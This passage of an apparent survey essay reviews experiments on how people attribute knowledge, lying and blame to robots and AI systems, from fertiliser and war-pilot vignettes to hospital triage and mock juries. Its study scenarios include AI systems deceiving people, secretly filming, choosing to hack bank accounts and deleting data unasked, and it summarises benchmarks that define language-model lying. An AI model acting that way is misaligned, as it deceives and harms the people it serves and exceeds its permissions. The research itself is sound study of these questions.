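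Kneer and Stuart measured recklessness by asking whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser would put people's health at risk. Participants gave the simplest robot much lower ratings than the other two (partial eta squared 0.347) and blamed it less (0.131). The emotions made no significant difference. People thought it about equally wrong for each robot to use the fertiliser, so they saw the simplest robot as an agent that had acted wrongly but was less to blame.

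Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot needs a theory of mind before people will consider it reckless and blame it. Their design can't establish this, because the more capable robot gained its theory of mind together with language and the concepts of pollution and health, and any of these could account for the difference in people's judgments.

The experiment provides some evidence against the worry that participants merely repeat what the story says. In every version the robot is aware of the risk of pollution, yet participants did not say that every robot knew about the risk to health, so they were paying attention to what the robot could understand. But they were also told that the simplest robot has no concept of human health, which is nearly the same as being told that it can't know about a danger to health. Participants may have reasoned sensibly from the whole description without believing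 that any real machine fits it.

They also judged Shill & Co., which owns the robot. When the robot was the simplest one, they considered the company more reckless (p = 0.002) and its decision to let Jarvis manage the fields more wrong (p < 0.001). They also tended to blame the company more, but this difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055, partial eta squared 0.017). Kneer and Stuart nevertheless say that people blame the owner less when the robot is more sophisticated. Kneer cites this as a finding of the experiment in the paper on lying, and warns that people who use robots to spread lies may escape some of the blame they deserve.

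Even a clearly significant result would not show that blame had moved from the company to the robot. Putting a robot in charge of fertiliser is more careless when the robot has no concept of pollution, and people could blame the company more for that carelessness regardless of how much they blamed the robot.

### Robots that paint

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022) found evidence from outside moral cases that people don't simply accept whatever a story implies about a robot's mind. Some participants read about a robot that can make decisions autonomously and "decides to create a piece of art". It splashes paint onto a canvas, and the result looks like an abstract painting. Others read the same story about a human, or a version in which the agent knocks over some paint by accident. A second experiment replaced the abstract painting with a fairly realistic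 landscape. The two experiments had 511 participants in total after exclusions.

People were nearly as willing to call the robot's painting art as the human's. The difference was small for the abstract painting (d = 0.33) and not significant for the landscape. But they were much less willing to call the robot an artist than the human (d of about 1.2 in both experiments). They were also reluctant to say that the robot wanted to make a painting, believed it was making one, or made one intentionally. In the abstract painting version where the agent decides to paint, average agreement with these claims was clearly above the midpoint for the human, but not for the robot.

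This is the best evidence against the view that participants just go along with the story. Mikalonytė and Kneer think people attribute mental states to robots more readily in moral cases than in artistic ones.

The wording may explain part of the contrast, though. In the fertiliser story, Jarvis "knows", and participants were asked whether Jarvis "knew". In the art story, the robot "decides", but participants were asked about wanting, believing and intending, so they had to infer more. People may attribute to a robot the mental states that a story names and less readily attribute others. The hotel story fits this explanation less well, because most people attributed an intention to deceive that the story had not mentioned. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by telling readers outright that the robot wants to paint.

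### Kind lies, hidden cameras and chatbots

People seem less certain about robot deception when they can answer "not sure". Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, told 169 people about a care robot that looks after Maria, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's. Maria asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago, but tells her he will be home soon. Asked whether this was deceptive, 93 people (55%) said yes, 38 said no and 38 were not sure. When asked how they would justify what the robot did, 14 mentioned its programming or said that a robot can't deceive.

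This is well below the 92% who said the robot receptionist lied, but it isn't a failed replication, because the question was about deception instead of lying and the robot's motive was kind. On average, people approved of what it did, which may have made them reluctant to use a critical word. Still, Kneer's participants could only answer yes or no, so some may have had doubts that his percentages don't show.

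Rosero and colleagues also asked participants whether anyone else had been deceptive. In the story about Maria, most people named nobody else. Another group of 161 people read about a cleaning robot that secretly films a guest in a holiday home, and 111 of them named the owner or manager of the house. People do see a human as deceptive too when the story includes one with an obvious reason to deceive. Participants in the hotel experiment answered questions only about Ken, so their answers don't show whether they would also have held the hotel responsible for its lying robot.

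People also see robots as less guilty when they have no story to judge. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 Americans pictures and two-sentence descriptions of real AI systems, along with animals, objects, a corporation and an adult human. Participants rated how far each could plan, control itself, and feel pleasure and pain. They also rated each one's moral agency, defined as how wrong it would be for it to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

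On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for planning and self-control, against 94 for an adult human. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat for moral agency. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest of the AI systems for moral agency, at 55, close to a chimpanzee. All the AI systems scored far below the corporation and the human. Cicero, a program by Meta that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control. It was described as able to use deceptive strategies, yet its moral agency score was low even compared with other AI systems.

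These ratings suggest that people judged the robot in the fertiliser story guilty in large part because the story described it as having a mind. They don't show that people would excuse a real chatbot, because the questions were about each system in general. Someone who rates ChatGPT about the same as a cat might still be angry when it gives them false information about a medicine.

Research on whether chatbots really lie suggests a better experiment. The researchers have to decide what a language model "believes" without a narrator to tell them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model about a claim three times in neutral terms, then asks two questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts them can count as a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes lying from hallucination, in which a model makes false statements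 by mistake. In that paper, a model lies if it has the right answer but gives a false one because its instructions or another goal favour doing so.

A vignette could describe a chatbot that behaves this way without using the words "knows" or "thinks". If most readers still said the chatbot lied and meant to deceive, they would not have got the idea from the narrator.

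## Who gets the blame when people and machines act together

In the stories about Ken and Jarvis, participants mostly judged one agent at a time. Real machines act on someone's behalf, and when one does harm, people can blame the machine, its user, its designers or the organisation that bought it. Kneer and his co-authors have studied how people divide responsibility among them, first with a story about a war crime and then one about a hospital. Several other groups published experiments on the same question in 2026, and some of their results seem to contradict Kneer's.

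### Two pilots and a general

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's case into a vignette experiment. They recruited 398 people through crowdworking websites in the US, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after exclusions. Participants read the story in their native language. Two countries are at war, and General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Depending on the version, the pilot is either Woods, "an experienced human pilot", or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

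Participants answered five questions on seven-point scales. They rated how morally wrong it was to drop the bomb, then how causally and morally responsible the pilot was for the deaths, and then did the same for General Smith.

The table gives Cohen's d for the difference between the human and AI versions.

| What participants rated | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
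| Moral responsibility of the pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Moral responsibility of the general | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average for pilot and general | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Only the differences for the pilot and the general are statistically significant. The country figures for these two are the same in the 2024 paper as in the draft that Kneer and Christen circulated in March 2023. The rest of the table comes from the draft.

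People thought the bombing about equally wrong whoever flew the aircraft. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, but its average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall, and in both the US and Germany. In Japan, it was not clearly different from the midpoint. The overall rating is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's remark that we baulk at holding machines responsible.

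By contrast, people held General Smith more responsible when he sent the AI system than when he sent Woods. In the US and Germany, his average rating was clearly above the midpoint only when he sent the AI system, while Japanese participants held him responsible in both versions.

The effect on the pilot's rating was about twice as large in Germany as in the US, but the evidence that the countries differ is weak (p = 0.088). Kneer and Christen emphasise how similar the three countries were. They also admit that the results may not hold elsewhere, because all three are rich, industrialised democracies.

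### Does this support Danaher?

Kneer and Christen think the experiment supports Danaher's claim that people look for someone to blame when a machine does harm. The average rating for EMEX2 and the general was above the midpoint of the scale and about as high as for the two humans. If participants had shared the intuitions of those who believe in responsibility gaps, they should have rated both EMEX2 and the general near the bottom.

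This shows that people hold someone responsible, but Danaher's claim is about retribution, and none of the five questions asked whether anyone should be punished. A participant could hold General Smith completely responsible and want him removed from command only to prevent a recurrence. Kneer and Christen call the evidence for retributivism mixed, but still suggest that people blame robots "possibly due to their strong retributivist nature".

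Participants may also have thought the general deserved blame. He sent an autonomous weapon into a war, which many people would consider reckless, and Nyholm would hold him responsible as the weapon's supervisor. High ratings for a general who may well deserve blame are therefore poor evidence of a retribution gap. A better study would describe a general who had taken every reasonable precaution, then measure whether participants still wanted someone punished.

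Another limitation is that participants could not rate the engineers who designed EMEX2 or the government that bought it. Someone who blamed the engineers may have expressed this by giving the machine a high rating.

Finally, the lack of a significant difference in the average for pilot and general doesn't prove that the two versions were equal. Kneer and Christen calculate that they had a better than 99% chance of detecting a medium difference (d = 0.5) if there was one. But with about 150 people in each group, the measured difference of 0.16 is compatible with a true difference from about zero to nearly 0.4. In Germany the measured difference was 0.33, and a study with 117 people would fail to detect a true difference of that size more often than not.

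Kneer and Christen also say that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. This is confusing, because people held the general *more* responsible when he sent the machine. The claim makes sense only if we compare the general who sent EMEX2 with Woods, the human pilot, who got a higher rating. But Woods dropped the bomb himself, so the difference may have nothing to do with machines. The experiment is good evidence that people put some blame on the machine, but not that the general escapes blame as a result.

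### The nurse in the loop

Ritsaart Reimann and Kneer ran two further experiments, set in a hospital, which they summarise in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026). The review copy of their abstract is anonymous, but the programme for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's meeting in Utrecht, ESPP (2026), lists it as their poster. An AI system called Astra, which sorts incoming patients by urgency, wrongly gives low priority to a patient, who then dies a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. Including the designers fixes one weakness of the war crime study, which gave participants no way to blame them.

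The first experiment had 260 participants and varied the nurse's role in Astra's decisions. The nurse either had to approve them (in the loop), could step in (on the loop), or had no role (out of the loop).

People gave the nurse, the IT staff and the board very similar ratings whether the nurse was in the loop or on the loop. Taking the nurse out of the loop made a very large difference to the nurse's rating (d above 1.39) and a fairly large one to the ratings of the IT staff and the board (d above 0.73). These statistics don't show the direction of the differences, but presumably people blamed the nurse less when the nurse could do nothing, and blamed the IT staff and the board more for setting up the system that way.

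Astra's blame rating was effectively the same in all three versions, so if the nurse's blame did fall, it did not shift to Astra.

Reimann and Kneer point out that scholars and regulators treat the difference between being in the loop and on the loop as very important. The result is also surprising because people often judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, and a nurse in the loop approves the fatal mistake, while one on the loop only fails to stop it. Perhaps participants focused on the fact that either nurse could have saved the patient. A small difference could still exist, since a study with groups of about 87 people would usually detect a medium difference but often miss a small one.

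### Tracking and tracing

The second experiment tested a more demanding idea of control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that humans have meaningful control over a machine only if two conditions hold. The *tracking* condition requires the machine to respond reliably to the reasons that the relevant people consider morally decisive. Astra, for example, would meet it by moving patients up the queue because they are in danger, but not by favouring patients who are cheap to treat. The *tracing* condition requires the machine's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities, limits and likely effects. A hospital would fail this condition if nobody there knew that Astra often misjudges elderly patients.

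On this view, a nurse who approves every decision may still lack meaningful control, because Astra may be responding to the wrong things, or nobody may understand it well enough to know when to overrule it.

Reimann and Kneer gave 520 people versions of the story in which the hospital met or violated these conditions, again with the nurse in, on or out of the loop. The violations affected ratings of the IT staff (partial eta squared 0.021) and the board (0.034), but not of the nurse or Astra. Reimann and Kneer call the effects pronounced, though they are fairly small by the usual benchmarks.

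They conclude that design failures "shift blame higher up the decision-making chain". But people apparently blamed the IT staff and the board more without blaming the nurse or Astra less, which would be an increase in blame rather than a shift.

This should worry anyone who supervises a badly designed machine. If nobody understands when Astra fails, the nurse has less chance of catching its mistakes and seems to deserve less blame, but participants did not blame the nurse less. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The experiment doesn't show which condition matters more, since the hospital either met both or violated both.

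Kneer was due to present data on the same kinds of control in Rome on 20 March 2026, according to Bauer's *Talk* (2026), a notice on the Experimental Philosophy Blog. Reimann and Kneer say they have tested further scenarios and kinds of control with 3,700 participants in total, but their abstract includes results only for the two experiments about Astra.

An experiment by another group suggests why people may care so little about the difference between being in the loop and on the loop. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let participants select from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Afterwards, people left with one action felt less morally responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those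 with six, apparently because they still had a real choice.

The people with only one action could still reject it, so they were formally in the loop. They also made better decisions than everyone else, because the AI system had removed the worse options. A hospital that restricted its nurses in this way might save lives but leave them feeling that they were not responsible for the deaths that still occurred.

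Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same however many actions they themselves had. According to the abstract, this was also true of the AI system, but the results section reports a significant difference between the system's ratings from participants with one action and those with six.

### Blaming the human teammate

Kneer and Christen warn that people misplace blame onto machines, but *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people shift responsibility onto the human. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a two-member team at a bank processed loan applications and something went wrong, such as discrimination against some applicants. It was unclear which member had caused the problem, and participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

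Participants held a human more responsible when the other team member was an AI system than when it was another human. When they judged a serious error by a team they were not part of, the human's share of responsibility was 65.6 with an AI teammate and 51.4 with a human one (d = 0.71). Participants showed the same pattern when they imagined being the human themselves, although the effect in the first study was smaller (47.8 against 40.8, d = 0.24).

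Much of the conflict disappears when one compares judgments of the same human across both versions of each study. People held the loan officer more responsible when the teammate was a machine, and General Smith more responsible when the pilot was a machine. Both results go against the suggestion that working with machines reduces the responsibility people assign to humans.

The bank and war crime studies still give different impressions of how much people blame the machine, and the response scales may explain part of this. Participants in the bank studies had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so whatever they took from the AI system went to the human. In the war crime study, they could give both EMEX2 and the general a 7. A larger share for the loan officer therefore doesn't show that people blamed the officer more in absolute terms, since they may just have blamed the AI system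 less.

The stories also differ in that everyone knew EMEX2 dropped the bomb, while nobody knew who had caused the error at the bank. Kneer and Christen told participants that EMEX2 could make its own decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the bank's AI system as less autonomous than a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for the shift in responsibility, but whether people thought the system had a mind did not. Autonomy is therefore a plausible explanation, though the evidence would be stronger if the study had varied autonomy in the story rather than measuring it alongside responsibility.

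### Who decided to hack the bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In their stories, the system hacks bank accounts after dealing with a human user. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only asks the system to make money, and the system chooses to hack. In a third, the system decides by itself to seek money and power. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI system gives the instructions and the human does the hacking. Participants rated the human's blame and the AI system's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

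| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders human to hack | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the human more than the AI system when the human ordered the crime, and the AI system more than the human when the AI system chose the crime itself. This fits the idea that a machine attracts more blame when it seems to make its own decisions. But when the AI system chose the crime, the user had made only an innocent request. People probably blamed the user less in that case partly because the user had done less wrong, whatever they thought about the machine's autonomy. Giving the AI system its own goal, as well as the choice of crime, made no further difference.

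Swapping the roles allows a cleaner comparison. A human who was asked only to make money and chose to hack got a blame rating of 94, while an AI system that did the same got 74. People blame the machine less than a human for the same act, but still blame it a good deal. Kneer and Christen found the same pattern with their pilots.

Carro and Lagnado also found that ratings depend on who else is in the story. When they added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored the results, people rated the user as less of a cause of the harm and less to blame, but rated the AI system about the same. In another experiment, they split the AI system into a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Where the AI chose to hack, the split lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same and ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

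This makes it more important that the war crime study left out the engineers. If Kneer and Christen had included them, people might have held General Smith less responsible, while EMEX2's rating might not have changed. That unchanged rating would be evidence against the suggestion that people blamed the machine only because they couldn't blame its makers.

### When the law rules out the machine

Courts can't hold an AI system liable, even if a jury blames it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. After some training in legal fault, each juror read two cases and divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, its user and the system itself. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data.

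About 36% of the jurors assigned the AI system some fault in at least one case, including one who assigned it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". The rest never blamed it, which suggests that high average blame ratings for robots in vignette studies may not carry over to a courtroom. The legal training and the option of answering "zero fault" may both have made jurors more reluctant to blame the machine.

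According to Kneer, people blame robots because they attribute guilty states of mind to them. Jurors who thought the AI systems they use every day were more able to plan or feel assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the cases, and even this link could be due to chance. But jurors may have imagined the systems in the cases differently from the ones they use, so this result doesn't rule out Kneer's explanation.

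Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system (73%), jurors moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim, rather than making the company answer for all of it as an employer answers for an employee. For example, one juror first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user.

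The 73% figure may overstate how common this is. Jurors who scale up everyone else's share to bring the total back to 100% automatically give some of the machine's fault to the victim and the user. Only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) gave the victim or the user more than this scaling would explain. No comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing that the machine couldn't be at fault, so some jurors may also just have changed their minds. Still, victims who get a larger share of the fault usually get less compensation, so shifting the machine's fault to them can cost them money.
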